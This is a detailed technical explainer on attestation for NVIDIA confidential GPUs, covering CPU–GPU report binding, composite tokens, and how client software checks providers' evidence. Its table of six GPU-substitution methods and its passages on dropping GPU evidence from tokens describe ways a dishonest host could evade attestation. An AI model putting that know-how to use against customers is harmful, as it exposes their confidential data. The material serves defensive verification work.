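CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs. Its path matters most to the hospital, and Gu and colleagues could establish the least about it because the software is closed-source. They saw the software fetch the right kinds of key and call encryption functions, which is consistent with proper protection, but they describe their account of the details as speculation.

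On the other five paths, the contents of most messages were safe, and the weaknesses were in the information around them. An attacker could use that information to infer what the GPU is doing and, in some cases, perhaps to interfere with it. On the unified-memory path, for example, a host might redirect the GPU to a malicious list of commands, though SEC2's signature check may stop those commands from running. These tests used a single GPU and driver versions 550 and 570. Gu and colleagues reported the problems to NVIDIA, so newer drivers may behave differently.

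### Changes with Blackwell

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. In 2023 Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described encrypted NVLink transfers for Hopper. The multi-GPU mode NVIDIA later released for Hopper, called Protected PCIe, encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. Gu and colleagues attribute this to performance. The mode works only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips, which route the NVLink traffic, and it assigns all eight GPUs to one confidential VM.

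Those switches handle readable data, so a verifier needs evidence from them as well as from the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a separate procedure for checking the switches.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts NVLink traffic too. It can also work with TDISP, a protocol that lets a GPU use a confidential VM's memory directly. However, Gu and colleagues cite release notes showing that both generations still relied on shared buffers as of driver version 590.

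Whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory is less clear. Hopper, like Graviton, leaves this memory unencrypted because it is inside the chip package. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the Blackwell B100 does encrypt it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* also describes data in GPU memory as encrypted, but omits memory from its list of boundaries that confidential mode encrypts. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, which NVIDIA updated for Blackwell, does not mention memory encryption among the changes. A user whose threat model includes someone opening the package therefore cannot safely rely on Blackwell to encrypt GPU memory.

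Chrapek and colleagues give examples of TEEs widely available from cloud companies in 2025, and the only GPUs among them are NVIDIA's. Researchers have designed confidential modes for other kinds of AI chip, and Gu and colleagues say the makers of those chips generally have more freedom to change the hardware.

### What confidential mode costs

Chrapek and colleagues ran Meta's open-weight language model Llama 2 on H100s with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 4% to 8%. The reduction shrank as inputs grew longer and as the GPU handled more requests at once.

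The fullest figures for Blackwell come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai. They compared confidential and ordinary runs on one server with eight B200s, with identical disks and model files.

| Hardware | Model and task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 2, answering prompts | 4–8% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), answering prompts | About 1.5% |
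| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answering prompts | About 3% |
| One B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B, answering prompts | About 2% |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, answering prompts with unmodified software | 35–39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, answering prompts with modified software | Under 1% |
| Eight B200s | Two in-house models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters, training | 10–13% |

As with Graviton and HIX, the slowdown comes mainly from communication, and the model's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. The CPU sends an encrypted command each time it starts a program on the GPU, and on a B200 this raised the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Generating text one token at a time takes many such commands.

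Asad and Grunseid built a test that imitates one step of text generation, with about 181 commands. It took 2,644 microseconds with confidential mode off and 6,358 with it on. The slower commands account for about 2,200 of the 3,700 microseconds added, so other delays must have contributed. When the researchers recorded the whole step in advance as a single unit, called a CUDA graph, the CPU no longer had to send each command separately, and the times fell to 2,500 and 2,589 microseconds, a difference of 4%.

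CUDA graphs and changes to the serving software also reduced the single-GPU loss from over a third to under 1%. The paper describes the two results as the same workload, but its list of configurations gives a small model for the first and a much larger one for the second, so some of the improvement may come from the choice of model.

Training loses more performance because the GPUs exchange data constantly, and encrypting NVLink traffic takes time however well the software is designed. The same overhead makes eight GPUs less efficient than four for MiniMax-M2.7. The memory overhead is small, at a fixed 700 megabytes per B200.

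A host could therefore answer prompts in confidential mode with little overhead if it configures the software well. But a host that loses a third of its capacity with standard software has a strong reason to turn the mode off. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time needed to start a confidential VM and attest the GPU, so neither figure includes it.

### What a valid report leaves out

A valid report shows that an NVIDIA GPU with a certain identity was in an approved state when it signed the report, but not what the GPU was running. In *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked whether attestation could identify the process, container or model running at a given time. NVIDIA's list of claims has no field for any of these, or for a prompt or response, so the GPU could produce the same report before serving the hospital,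 while serving another customer or while idle.

The report also omits NVIDIA's driver program, which runs on the CPU in the confidential VM, even though the verifier fetches reference values labeled "driver". In another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes loading a modified version of the driver and finding that attestation still passed. A reply explained that the measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver program itself.

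This omission matters because the driver handles the hospital's notes before encryption and holds the keys that protect them on the way to the GPU. A malicious driver could copy both while the GPU kept signing valid reports. The driver therefore has to be verified from the CPU side, through the VM's measurements and its checks on the software it loads. Those checks are not always in place. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) describes tests on a Google Cloud confidential VM with Secure Boot disabled, and for that reason does not claim that the security configuration was complete.

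## 2023 to 2025: combining GPU and CPU reports, and what a swapped GPU changes

The driver in the confidential VM handles the hospital's notes before they are encrypted, but the GPU's report does not cover that driver. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) adds that a compromised driver could interfere with the negotiation of the encryption keys.

The confidential VM also decides whether to use the GPU, so an accurate GPU report gives no protection if the VM's software ignores a failed check. Intel (2026) therefore describes GPU-only attestation as incomplete and recommends checking the CPU's evidence as well.

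### What the CPU's quote adds

A VM protected by Intel TDX cannot sign its own quote. The CPU gives it a local report, which is valid only on that server, and the VM passes this to a quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs outside the VM in an enclave of its own. The quoting enclave signs the report with a key that Intel's certificates vouch for. CENSUS lists the fields that a verifier most needs to check:

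- a measurement of the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the VM from the host;
- a measurement of the VM's start-up firmware;
- four registers that accumulate further measurements while the VM starts and runs;
- 64 bytes that the VM fills in itself, usually with a nonce or the fingerprint of a key.

None of these fields is specifically for the GPU driver. The VM's operating system has to extend the chain of checks to it, and CENSUS suggests two Linux features for this. IMA records fingerprints of files as the system uses them, and dm-verity checks the contents of a disk against a known fingerprint. If the quote covers the disk's fingerprint, and the hospital compares that fingerprint with the one for the image it approved, a modified driver on the disk will show up as a mismatch.

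### From start-up to the first prompt

Preparing the hospital's VM and its H100 involves these steps:

1. The VM starts, and the CPU records measurements of its software.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on session keys. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, found that this happens before the GPU's main management firmware starts.
3. Software in the VM requests the GPU's report and checks it, or sends it to a verifier.
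4. If the report passes, the software sets the GPU to "ready".
5. The VM receives the keys to the encrypted model and begins to accept prompts.

NVIDIA gives the same basic order for the H100: secure session first, then attestation, then running code.

The fourth step, setting the GPU to ready, shows only that someone in the VM issued a command, which they could have done without checking the GPU first. Google Cloud tells customers to confirm that the driver displays "CC status: ON" and then to issue this single command, which they must repeat after every reboot. CENSUS found that the ready state is a useful safeguard because nothing runs on the GPU without it. But the state has no formal definition and does not appear in the attestation report. The hospital needs to know that the VM's start-up software always checks the GPU before issuing the command, and it can learn this only from the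 CPU's measurements of that software.

Withholding keys adds a second barrier outside the VM. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs* (Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) outlines a training system in which a key broker releases the keys to the model and the data only after both the CPU and the GPU pass attestation. Without the keys, the application exits. Even if a badly written script inside the VM marks a bad GPU as ready, the script cannot make the broker release a key.

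*EnclaveX* adds a third condition because the wrong person may still get into an approved VM. Many cloud services run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers, and its administrators can open a command line inside a confidential VM. *EnclaveX* first checks the VM and its GPUs together. A module in the VM's operating system then measures the AI application, and the key service sends secrets to the application only if it matches the user's policy.

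### One token for two chips

Checking the CPU and GPU normally means dealing with two manufacturers' services. Intel Trust Authority, a verification service that Intel runs, combines them. Yeluri and colleagues describe a process in which the relying party makes one request and receives one result:

1. A client program in the VM obtains a signed nonce from Intel.
2. The client passes the nonce to the GPU through the driver, and collects the GPU's report and the CPU's quote.
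3. It sends both to Intel.
4. Intel checks the quote itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
5. NVIDIA returns a signed token. Intel checks the signature, copies the token's contents into a larger token and signs that.
6. The relying party verifies Intel's signature and compares the contents with its own policy.

A request can cover up to eight GPUs. The token has a section called "tdx" for the CPU and another called "nvgpu", which contains an overall result and a separate entry for each GPU.

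Intel's sample token shows why a relying party has to read both sections. The overall GPU result is true, but the CPU section lists the platform's security components as "OutOfDate" and cites six Intel security advisories. A valid signature from Intel therefore doesn't mean everything in the token is acceptable. If the hospital's software checked only the GPU result, it would send notes to a server with known, unpatched problems. The sample token expires five minutes after Intel issues it, which limits how long anyone can present it as current.

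In another of Intel's examples, one of two GPUs fails because its measurements and its driver and firmware versions don't match the reference values. The overall result is false, but the separate entries let an operator identify the faulty GPU and take it out of service.

If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel returns an error instead of a token, even if the CPU's quote is valid. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, so Intel recommends that client programs retry. Customers can have Intel use a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier, which reduces this dependence on NVIDIA but does not remove it.

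Software that fails closed should withhold the notes in either case, but the operator needs to know which problem to fix. In *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, part of a reference design for confidential AI, NVIDIA asks that key brokers record whether they released a key, refused to release it or could not reach a service they depend on.

Combining the results in one token makes it harder for a relying party to check one chip and forget the other, but it does not prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same server. Intel collects the two pieces of evidence independently and allows the GPU to be on a remote server, so a report borrowed from another GPU could still be a problem.

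### Separate checks on Google Cloud

Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* divides attestation into checks of the VM, the GPU driver and the GPU. Customers can verify the VM through Google's attestation service, which checks a quote from a virtual TPM, a TPM implemented in software. Because Google manages the virtual TPM, this option suits only customers who trust Google. Others can request a report signed by the CPU's hardware instead.

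Google recommends Secure Boot, which allows only GPU drivers signed by the maker of the Linux distribution. Google calls the official driver the root of trust for checking the GPU because it sets up the encrypted session. Customers check the GPU itself with a separate tool, which can collect the evidence and verify it in two stages.

This arrangement gives customers more control over each step, and if one service fails, they may still see the result from another. But the customer has to write the rule for combining the results, including what to do when one is missing.

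Google's documentation also shows that a legitimate system can fail a measurement check. GPU attestation on Google's confidential VMs sometimes fails with a mismatch in record 9, and Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. Until then, customers have to stop the VM and start it again, because rebooting from inside the VM does not help. Unlike skipping the record, this workaround still requires the GPU to pass the full check.

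### The CENSUS test

CENSUS, a security company, tested confidential VMs with TDX and H100s on Google Cloud in early 2025, when Google offered these VMs only as a private preview. Intel's composite method did not work there because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS linked the CPU and GPU checks itself.

It wrote a server program to run in the VM and a client to run on the user's computer. They worked together as follows:

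1. The client sends the server a nonce.
2. The server creates a new key pair and a certificate containing the nonce. It then obtains a CPU quote that includes both the nonce and a fingerprint of the certificate.
3. The client checks Intel's signature, the VM's measurements, the nonce and the fingerprint.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server at the other end uses the same certificate.
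5. The server checks that confidential mode is on, developer mode is off and the GPU is ready. It then attests the GPU, using a nonce that it generates itself, and sends the resulting token to the client.
6. The client validates the token with NVIDIA and applies its own policy.
7. The client uploads its work through the same server.

The certificate ties the encrypted connection to the VM that produced the quote, so a host cannot redirect the client to a different VM after the CPU check. The link to the GPU is less direct because the client does not choose the GPU's nonce and relies on the server program to report the GPU's mode correctly. The client can trust those parts of the test only as much as it trusts the measurements of the VM's software.

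In this sequence, the GPU is already in the ready state before attestation begins. The client keeps the user's data away from an unchecked GPU by waiting until the last step to upload anything.

CENSUS concluded that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended, but that outsiders could verify some parts much better than others. It rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from public source code and obtained the same measurement as Intel's official version. It could not do the same for the TDX module, because Intel provided no tools or instructions. CENSUS could use a Google tool to reproduce the expected measurement of the VM's start-up firmware, but Google had not published that firmware's source code. A customer can therefore confirm that the approved firmware is running but cannot inspect what it does.

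According to CENSUS, Intel can derive the private key that certifies a server's quotes, so it could re-sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely. It is more concerned about users who accept a token from Intel's Trust Authority service without comparing it with the original quote, because they then depend on that service as well as the hardware. During the tests, CENSUS found a non-malicious bug and reported it to Intel as evidence that this risk is practical.

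### An ordinary GPU in a confidential VM

NVIDIA does not appear to have documented what its unmodified driver would do if the hospital's host attached an A100, or an H100 with confidential mode off, to a working confidential VM. The evidence comes mainly from NVIDIA's developer forum and outside experiments, and the results are inconsistent.

A reply in the forum thread *Is it possible for an H100 without CC mode to run* explains the basic obstacle to using such a GPU with a confidential VM. The reply is apparently from NVIDIA staff, since it refers to "our" driver. A GPU normally copies data directly from the VM's memory, but TDX and SEV-SNP block devices outside the confidential VM from doing this, so the attempt causes a fault. Someone could modify the driver to place its buffers in shared memory, which the GPU can read, but NVIDIA does not support this.

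*Use non-CC GPU with CVM* describes an attempt to use an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, with an AMD confidential VM. NVIDIA's open-source driver seemed to contain code for sharing memory in such a VM. With SEV, the older form of AMD's protection, the GPU ran but the data came back as ciphertext. With SEV-SNP, the VM produced an error. The reply invited the user to modify the driver but warned that such a system would fail attestation.

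*Towards GPU Passthrough in Intel TDX* (Sato, Uranami and colleagues) describes patches to the Linux kernel and NVIDIA's driver that allow an ordinary GPU to run in a SEV-SNP VM. The VM marks the memory pages to be shared, and the CPU stops encrypting them. The GPU reads the pages directly, and the VM then makes them private again. Data moved at about 22.0 gigabytes per second, compared with 26.9 on a server with no virtual machine. Many AI programs spend more time on calculation than on moving data, so a user would probably not notice the difference.

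Sato and colleagues wrote in 2025 that TDX had no equivalent. A TDX VM cannot make a page shared without the hypervisor and the TDX module, and the researchers expected this to be slower. However, according to a reply in *TDX Confidential VM with non-CC GPU*, older GPUs can work with TDX if the data passes through shared buffers. The reply gives no instructions, so it is unclear whether the standard driver can do this.

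A host should not be able to install the modified software without the hospital noticing. If the host only swaps the GPU, the VM's approved software will probably fail or produce garbled results. If the host also replaces the kernel, the CPU's measurements should change. A modified driver changes them only if the VM's operating system includes the driver in its measurements. The hospital must also compare the measurements with trusted reference values, because the CPU will sign a valid quote even for a VM that sends its data to the GPU unencrypted.

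Using a non-confidential VM is easier for the host. A user in *Pass-through cc-disabled H100 to a non-confidential VM* began testing this setup by turning off confidential mode and resetting the GPU with one command. The driver can then use the GPU normally, but the VM has no CPU quote of its own.

### Six ways to substitute a GPU

The table assumes that the host does not present a borrowed report.

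| Substitution | Does the model still run? | What can the host read? | What evidence appears? | Which check catches it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An older or consumer GPU with no device key | Yes in an ordinary VM; in a confidential VM, it may need modified software | Prompts, answers and weights on the GPU | A CPU quote if the VM is confidential, but no GPU report | Requiring a GPU report |
| An H100 with confidential mode off | Yes in an ordinary VM; in a confidential VM, it may need modified software | Prompts, answers and weights on the GPU | A CPU quote if the VM is confidential; the driver lists confidential mode as off | Checking the mode inside the VM and requiring a GPU report |
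| An H100 in developer mode | Yes | Performance counters at least, and possibly all the data | A CPU quote and possibly a GPU report; the driver lists developer mode as on | Checking for developer mode inside the VM |
| A confidential GPU with outdated firmware | Yes | Depends on the flaw in the firmware | A genuine report containing the old version number | Setting a minimum version and checking for revoked reference files |
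| Seven confidential GPUs where the host promised eight | Yes, if the software can run on seven | Nothing more, unless an ordinary GPU does the eighth one's work | Seven valid reports and a successful overall result | Counting the reports and comparing the GPUs' identifiers |
| A different GPU after the check | Not until the VM and the new GPU set up a session | Nothing while the old session holds; possibly everything if the VM accepts the new GPU unchecked | The old token, until it expires | Attesting again after every reset and at intervals |

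The first two cases should be the easiest to catch. An older GPU has no key to sign a report with, and Intel's C client requires confidential mode to be on before it collects evidence. The host is most likely to get away with a swap when the software accepts the CPU's quote alone.

Developer mode is harder to detect from outside, since NVIDIA's token does not explicitly indicate the mode. Software inside the VM can query the driver. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* lists separate values for whether the confidential feature is enabled and whether developer tools are on, and the CENSUS server checked both. But the GPU does not sign the driver's response. A modified driver could return the expected values, so this check again depends on the CPU's evidence about the VM's software.

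Outdated firmware can pass verification because the verifier checks it against the reference values for whichever version the GPU reports. Unless NVIDIA has revoked the certificate for that version's reference file, the relying party needs its own rule about which versions to accept. One of Intel's sample policies requires an exact driver version, firmware version and GPU model.

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of firmware and driver. It also states that NVIDIA does not support downgrading one Hopper firmware package from version 1.8.0 or later to version 1.7.1 or earlier. This may discourage a host from installing old firmware, but the hardware does not necessarily prevent it. Requiring the newest version of everything can also cause problems. When CENSUS installed driver version 565 instead of version 550, which the deployment guide specified,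 the VM crashed.

Intel's sample policies would not detect a missing GPU on a machine that should have eight. They require a successful overall result and then test every GPU listed in the token, but they don't count them, so a token listing seven good GPUs would pass. The relying party has to know how many GPUs to expect, and should get that number from its contract or its own configuration, not from the VM.

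A GPU may be missing because of an ordinary fault. *Only 4/8 GPUs can be initialized with AMD SEV-SNP* describes a confidential VM that was assigned eight GPUs but could start only four. A more serious possibility is that one GPU in an eight-GPU system is present but not confidential. Intel's C client returns an error if any GPU in the system is of an unsupported type. The documentation for Intel's Go client describes collecting evidence from every supported GPU and does not mention an error for unsupported ones. If the Go client skips an older, unsupported GPU, the token will contain seven good results and nothing about the eighth.

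NVIDIA wrote its driver on the assumption that all GPUs in a system have the same confidential-computing status. According to a comment in the source code, in a copy hosted by DragonFly BSD, this is true "by current policy". The comment doesn't cover what the driver does if a host mixes confidential and non-confidential GPUs.

Swapping the GPU after the check should interrupt the work instead of silently exposing it. The replacement GPU does not have the session keys, so it cannot decrypt messages meant for the original. Google warns that even restarting one of NVIDIA's background services can break the secure connection and force a reboot of the VM. After the reboot, someone must set the GPU to ready again.

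If the service's start-up script sets the GPU to ready during recovery without repeating the attestation, the VM may accept whatever the host has attached. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100* recommends attesting the GPU again periodically while the VM is working. The hospital can also encrypt its notes to a key that exists only in the VM's memory. A reboot destroys that key, so the hospital's software has to obtain new evidence before it can send anything else.

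## 2024 to 2026: how a user's software notices a missing GPU report

Several companies now sell access to language models on confidential GPUs and publish evidence that customers can check. The customer's software has to confirm that this evidence is genuine and also notice when the GPU's report is missing. A missing report is easy to overlook because every other check can still pass.

### One request from start to finish

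NEAR AI runs open-weight models on H100s and H200s and provides two programs for verifying them, one for the machine and one for its responses. If the hospital sent its notes to one of these models, its software would work through these steps:

1. It generates a nonce and requests an attestation for the chosen model.
2. The server returns a TDX quote, the GPU's evidence, the identifier of a signing key and a list of the programs in the VM.
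3. The software verifies the quote against Intel's certificates.
4. It checks that the bytes the VM filled in for itself commit to both the nonce and the signing key.
5. It forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, and requires a pass and a matching nonce.
6. It computes a fingerprint of the program list and compares it with the one in the quote.
7. It sends the prompt and receives the response.
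8. It downloads a signature for that response. The signature covers a fingerprint of the request and another of the response, and the software compares both with its own copies.
9. It works out which key made the signature, requests a fresh attestation for that key and repeats the earlier checks.

The signing key ties the response to the hardware. The confidential VM signs each response with the key's private half, which stays inside the VM, and the CPU's quote commits to the public half. A valid quote alone would not be enough, because a host could fetch a genuine quote from a confidential VM and compute the answer on another server. Phala, which runs a similar service, warns its customers that a valid hardware quote does not verify a particular response.

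The GPU's connection to the response is weaker. Its report contains the hospital's nonce but not the signing key, so the hospital relies on the VM's software to request the report from the GPU that runs the model. The fresh attestation at the end also leaves a small gap in time. NEAR AI points out that this attestation shows valid hardware holds the key, but not which attestation applied when the VM signed the response.

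The signature arrives only after the hospital has sent its notes. A bad signature would reveal that the wrong server had answered, but that server would already have the notes. NEAR AI therefore also offers a mode in which the hospital encrypts the prompt with an attested key.

### Three places to check the GPU

In NEAR AI's procedure, the hospital's own software checks the GPU. Other providers do this check in a gateway or in the VM that runs the model.

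The report a Phala customer downloads describes Phala's gateway, which receives prompts and forwards them to a model elsewhere. The customer's software checks the nonce, the gateway's quote and the expiry date of the gateway's keys, and compares the gateway's software with a list of reviewed releases. It then confirms that its connection ends at an attested key before sending anything.

The gateway has to check the machine that runs the model. *Private AI Gateway* describes an open-source gateway that verifies the model's server, confirms that the connection leads to that server, and then forwards the prompt. The gateway signs a receipt after the final response has passed through. Phala's receipts cite the evidence that the gateway gathered about the model's server, but what that evidence covers varies by provider. A valid report from the gateway therefore does not establish that anyone checked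 a GPU.

Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes a check inside the model's VM. As the VM starts, its code runs an NVIDIA tool on every GPU to confirm that confidential mode is on, and stops the start-up if a GPU fails. The CPU's quote covers this code, so a quote with the right measurements implies that the GPUs passed, and the customer doesn't need to see a GPU report.

The customer does not check the model's VM directly either. The full chain works like this:

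1. The customer's software verifies a CPU quote from Tinfoil's router, which runs in a confidential VM of its own. It compares the measurements with those that Tinfoil has published in a public, append-only log.
2. It confirms that its encrypted connection ends at the key in that quote.
3. The router makes similar checks on the VM that runs the model. The router's measured code includes a list of which software may serve which model, so Tinfoil cannot change the list without changing the router's measurements.
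4. The model's VM could start only if its GPUs passed.

This simplifies the customer's task, but someone has to confirm that the measured code contains the GPU check. Tinfoil publishes the source code and says that anyone can rebuild the VM image byte for byte. The router repeats its checks periodically, but Tinfoil describes the GPU check only as a start-up step, so a later CPU quote contains no new evidence from the GPU.

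COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing* describes the same approach for a network of workers that run models in TDX VMs. A worker's VM fails to start without a valid GPU, and the result of the GPU check does not appear in the certificate that clients see.

| Where the GPU check happens | What the user's software receives | What missing GPU evidence means |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's software (NEAR AI) | A CPU quote and GPU evidence | Failure |
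| In a gateway (Phala) | The gateway's CPU quote and a signed receipt | It depends on the provider behind the gateway and what the receipt cites |
| In the model's VM as it starts (Tinfoil, COCOON) | A CPU quote | Nothing unusual |

A dishonest host could exploit this difference by claiming to follow Tinfoil's design while running a VM with no GPU check. The CPU would still sign a valid quote. Chutes, another provider, warns in *I Built an Open Source TEE Stack for Confidential GPU Compute* that some services supply such a quote while the GPU and its memory are entirely outside the protected area. A customer who receives no GPU report should therefore accept the quote only if its measurements match software known to refuse an unverified GPU.

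### How client software treats the gap

*bitrouter-attestation*, an open-source library that checks NEAR AI's service, records nine checks for each server, including the one by NVIDIA's service, and accepts the server only if they all pass. Missing GPU evidence or an error from NVIDIA's service counts as a failed check.

*venice-e2ee-proxy* leaves the decision to the user. This program encrypts prompts for Venice, a company that resells access to several confidential providers, and it has three settings for GPU evidence. Version 0.1.1 can't verify that evidence, which leads to some odd results:

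| Setting | GPU evidence missing | GPU evidence present |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Refuses | Refuses, because it has no way to verify the evidence |
| When present | Accepts | Refuses, for the same reason |
| Never | Accepts | Accepts without checking |

If the program checks GPU evidence only "when present", it accepts a host that leaves out the evidence and refuses one that supplies it. Adding a working verifier would fix the refusal, but a host with a non-confidential GPU could still avoid the check by sending no evidence.

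A provider's own tools can have the same weakness. NEAR AI's separate program for checking a server's connection certificate verifies the GPU only if the server's reply includes GPU evidence. A user who ran that program alone could get a successful result for a server that sent no GPU evidence.

### Deleting the GPU from a composite token

Every provider described so far has its own format, so a relying party that uses several of them has to write rules for each. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA propose a common format in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (2026). Its tokens cover a CPU, a VM and its GPUs, and it is for confidential VMs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The format remains an individual proposal to the IETF. The July 2026 version renames many of the VM fields but keeps the overall status, binding and purpose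 fields from the May version by Kostal and colleagues.

Their sample token contains one entry each for the CPU, the VM's software and a GPU, called "gpu_0". Each entry and the token as a whole have the status "affirming", the best available.

Suppose that the hospital's host attaches an ordinary GPU and submits no GPU evidence. The host could not simply delete "gpu_0" from an existing token, because this would break the verifier's signature. But the verifier might issue and sign a new token with only the other two entries:

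| Field | Sample token | Token without GPU evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overall status | Affirming | Affirming |
| All components bound | True | Could still be true |
| CPU | Affirming | Affirming |
| VM software | Affirming | Affirming |
| GPU | Affirming | No entry |

The overall status may be no better than the worst entry in the token, under a rule from *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), the IETF draft for the general format on which this one builds. A failed GPU would lower the status, but a GPU with no entry has no effect on it. The schema in the latest IETF version requires at least one entry, without specifying which, and makes the overall status optional. A policy that checks only the overall status would therefore treat the machine as trustworthy and release the hospital's notes.

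Kostal and colleagues assume that the VM has at least one confidential GPU, so a careful verifier could refuse to issue a token without one, but their draft doesn't require this. They tell relying parties to release secrets only when every component included in the attestation is bound and trusted, which doesn't cover a GPU that the host left out.

The "ear_all_submods_bound" field doesn't solve this problem either. It records whether the components in the token are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". If the GPU is missing from the token, the field may still be "true", because the CPU and the VM's software may still be bound to each other. The field is also optional, and the draft gives no procedure for establishing that a GPU is bound to a VM.

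The purpose field, "ear_nvidia_purpose", lets a relying party reject a genuine GPU report that was made for another reason. For example, a data centre's management system can request evidence from a GPU without going through any customer's VM, and that evidence would not show that the GPU was protecting a customer's data. In the sample, the purpose is "CC-Bounce-Buffer", which refers to confidential mode with shared buffers, and a relying party can reject an entry with any other purpose. The field could also make up for the lack of an explicit mode in NVIDIA's existing list of claims.

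The sample token's overall status hides other details. The CPU entry is "affirming" even though it lists the platform as "OutOfDate" and cites two Intel security advisories. The GPU entry is also "affirming", although the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware. It also lists the GPU as a GH100, a Hopper chip, but compares it with reference values for GB100, a Blackwell chip. These may just be mistakes in an example, but a policy that checks only the status would accept all of them.

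If the hospital had paid for eight H100s, its software would need a rule along these lines:

- The token has a valid signature, contains the hospital's nonce and has not expired.
- It has exactly eight GPU entries with eight different identities.
- Every GPU is an H100 with a status of "affirming".
- Every entry's purpose matches the confidential mode that the hospital expects.
- The binding field is "true". A missing or "unknown" value counts as a failure.

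The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share the customer's secrets with each other over NVLink. A large model split across eight GPUs normally depends on that sharing, so it falls outside the draft's trust model even if all eight GPUs pass.

Even if one signature covered the whole server, the verifier would still need to know how many GPUs to expect. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) describes a design in which a security chip on the server signs a list with a label and a fingerprint for each device's evidence. The program that collects the evidence is untrusted. If it drops the GPU's evidence but leaves the GPU on the list, the verifier will find the mismatch. If it also drops the GPU from the list, the signature remains valid, and the verifier can detect the gap only by comparing the list with a separate record of the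 devices the server should contain. The format is for data centre operators and leaves checks by tenants out of scope, but a tenant who wants to detect a missing GPU needs the same kind of record.

### A daily check of the providers

The computer scientist Andrew Miller runs a public registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, that tests these services every day at 13:17 UTC. A program requests evidence for each model on its list, runs up to seven checks on that evidence and saves the results in a dated file. Among other things, it checks whether the CPU quote is valid, whether the quote commits to the signing key and whether the GPU passed. Anyone can download the code and repeat the tests.

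A snapshot whose latest entries date from 5 May 2026 lists 22 models or services from four providers:

| Result | Number of rows |
|---|---|
| Valid CPU quote and GPU evidence | 9 |
| Valid CPU quote, no GPU evidence | 2 |
| No check completed | 11 |

The last group has several causes. NEAR AI no longer offered two of the models under the names the registry used. Two requests to Venice timed out after a minute, and a third found no attestation for the model. The registry could not connect to two of Tinfoil's six entries, and the other four have blanks in every column. In the registry, a blank can mean either missing evidence or a check that does not apply, so these blanks don't show that Tinfoil failed. The registry's separate manual audit gave Tinfoil its higher rating.

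Only one of the 22 rows, a Venice model that runs on NEAR AI's servers, has a green mark in the summary column. That row also shows a failed check for the server behind the gateway, and four NEAR AI rows with the same results have no green mark. The summary column counts only the checks that the registry requires for each type of service, so its marks are hard to compare across providers.

Both rows with a CPU quote but no GPU evidence are for models that RedPill, another reseller, obtains from Chutes. According to the registry, the evidence from Chutes is too limited to audit. The GPUs may have been confidential, but someone who reached them through RedPill could not tell.

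In *Make privacy claims from live evidence*, Chutes sets out what others may claim about its service. A website may say that the evidence had the expected format, but it may say that attestation passed only if someone has verified the CPU quote cryptographically. Chutes also tells users to look for a "confidential_compute" field in its catalogue and not to rely on "-TEE" in a model's name. These limits are sensible, but the page describes cryptographic proof only in terms of the CPU quote, so a user who followed it could still fail to notice that the GPU report is missing.

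### Weaknesses behind a successful result

By the registry's own account, its results inherit a flaw from Phala's *private-ai-verifier*, a program for checking several providers. NVIDIA and Intel sign the tokens that contain their verdicts, but the program was reading those tokens without verifying the signatures. A token that comes straight from NVIDIA over an encrypted connection may still be trustworthy without that check, but one that passes through the provider proves almost nothing. *bitrouter-attestation* does check the signature, using a copy of NVIDIA's key that the user has configured.

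A service can also substitute a different model on the correct hardware. On 5 May 2026, a client program called hermes-agent requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI, which silently substituted Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The program detected the swap by comparing the model name in the attestation with the name it had requested. The registry does not list a reason for the swap. NEAR AI's error messages mention model aliases, so the service may have been redirecting requests for an old model to a newer one, with no intent to deceive. Either way, the GPU's report could not have revealed the change.

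NEAR AI had already fixed a more serious problem. In March and April 2026, it removed a setting that let the operator redirect the gateway to different servers, and it made the gateway check each server's CPU and GPU evidence before using that server. According to the registry, the gateway still had no list of approved software, so it would accept any up-to-date TDX VM, regardless of what software it ran. Hermes-agent makes up for this by keeping its own list of approved software for each model, but customers with simpler clients don't get that protection.

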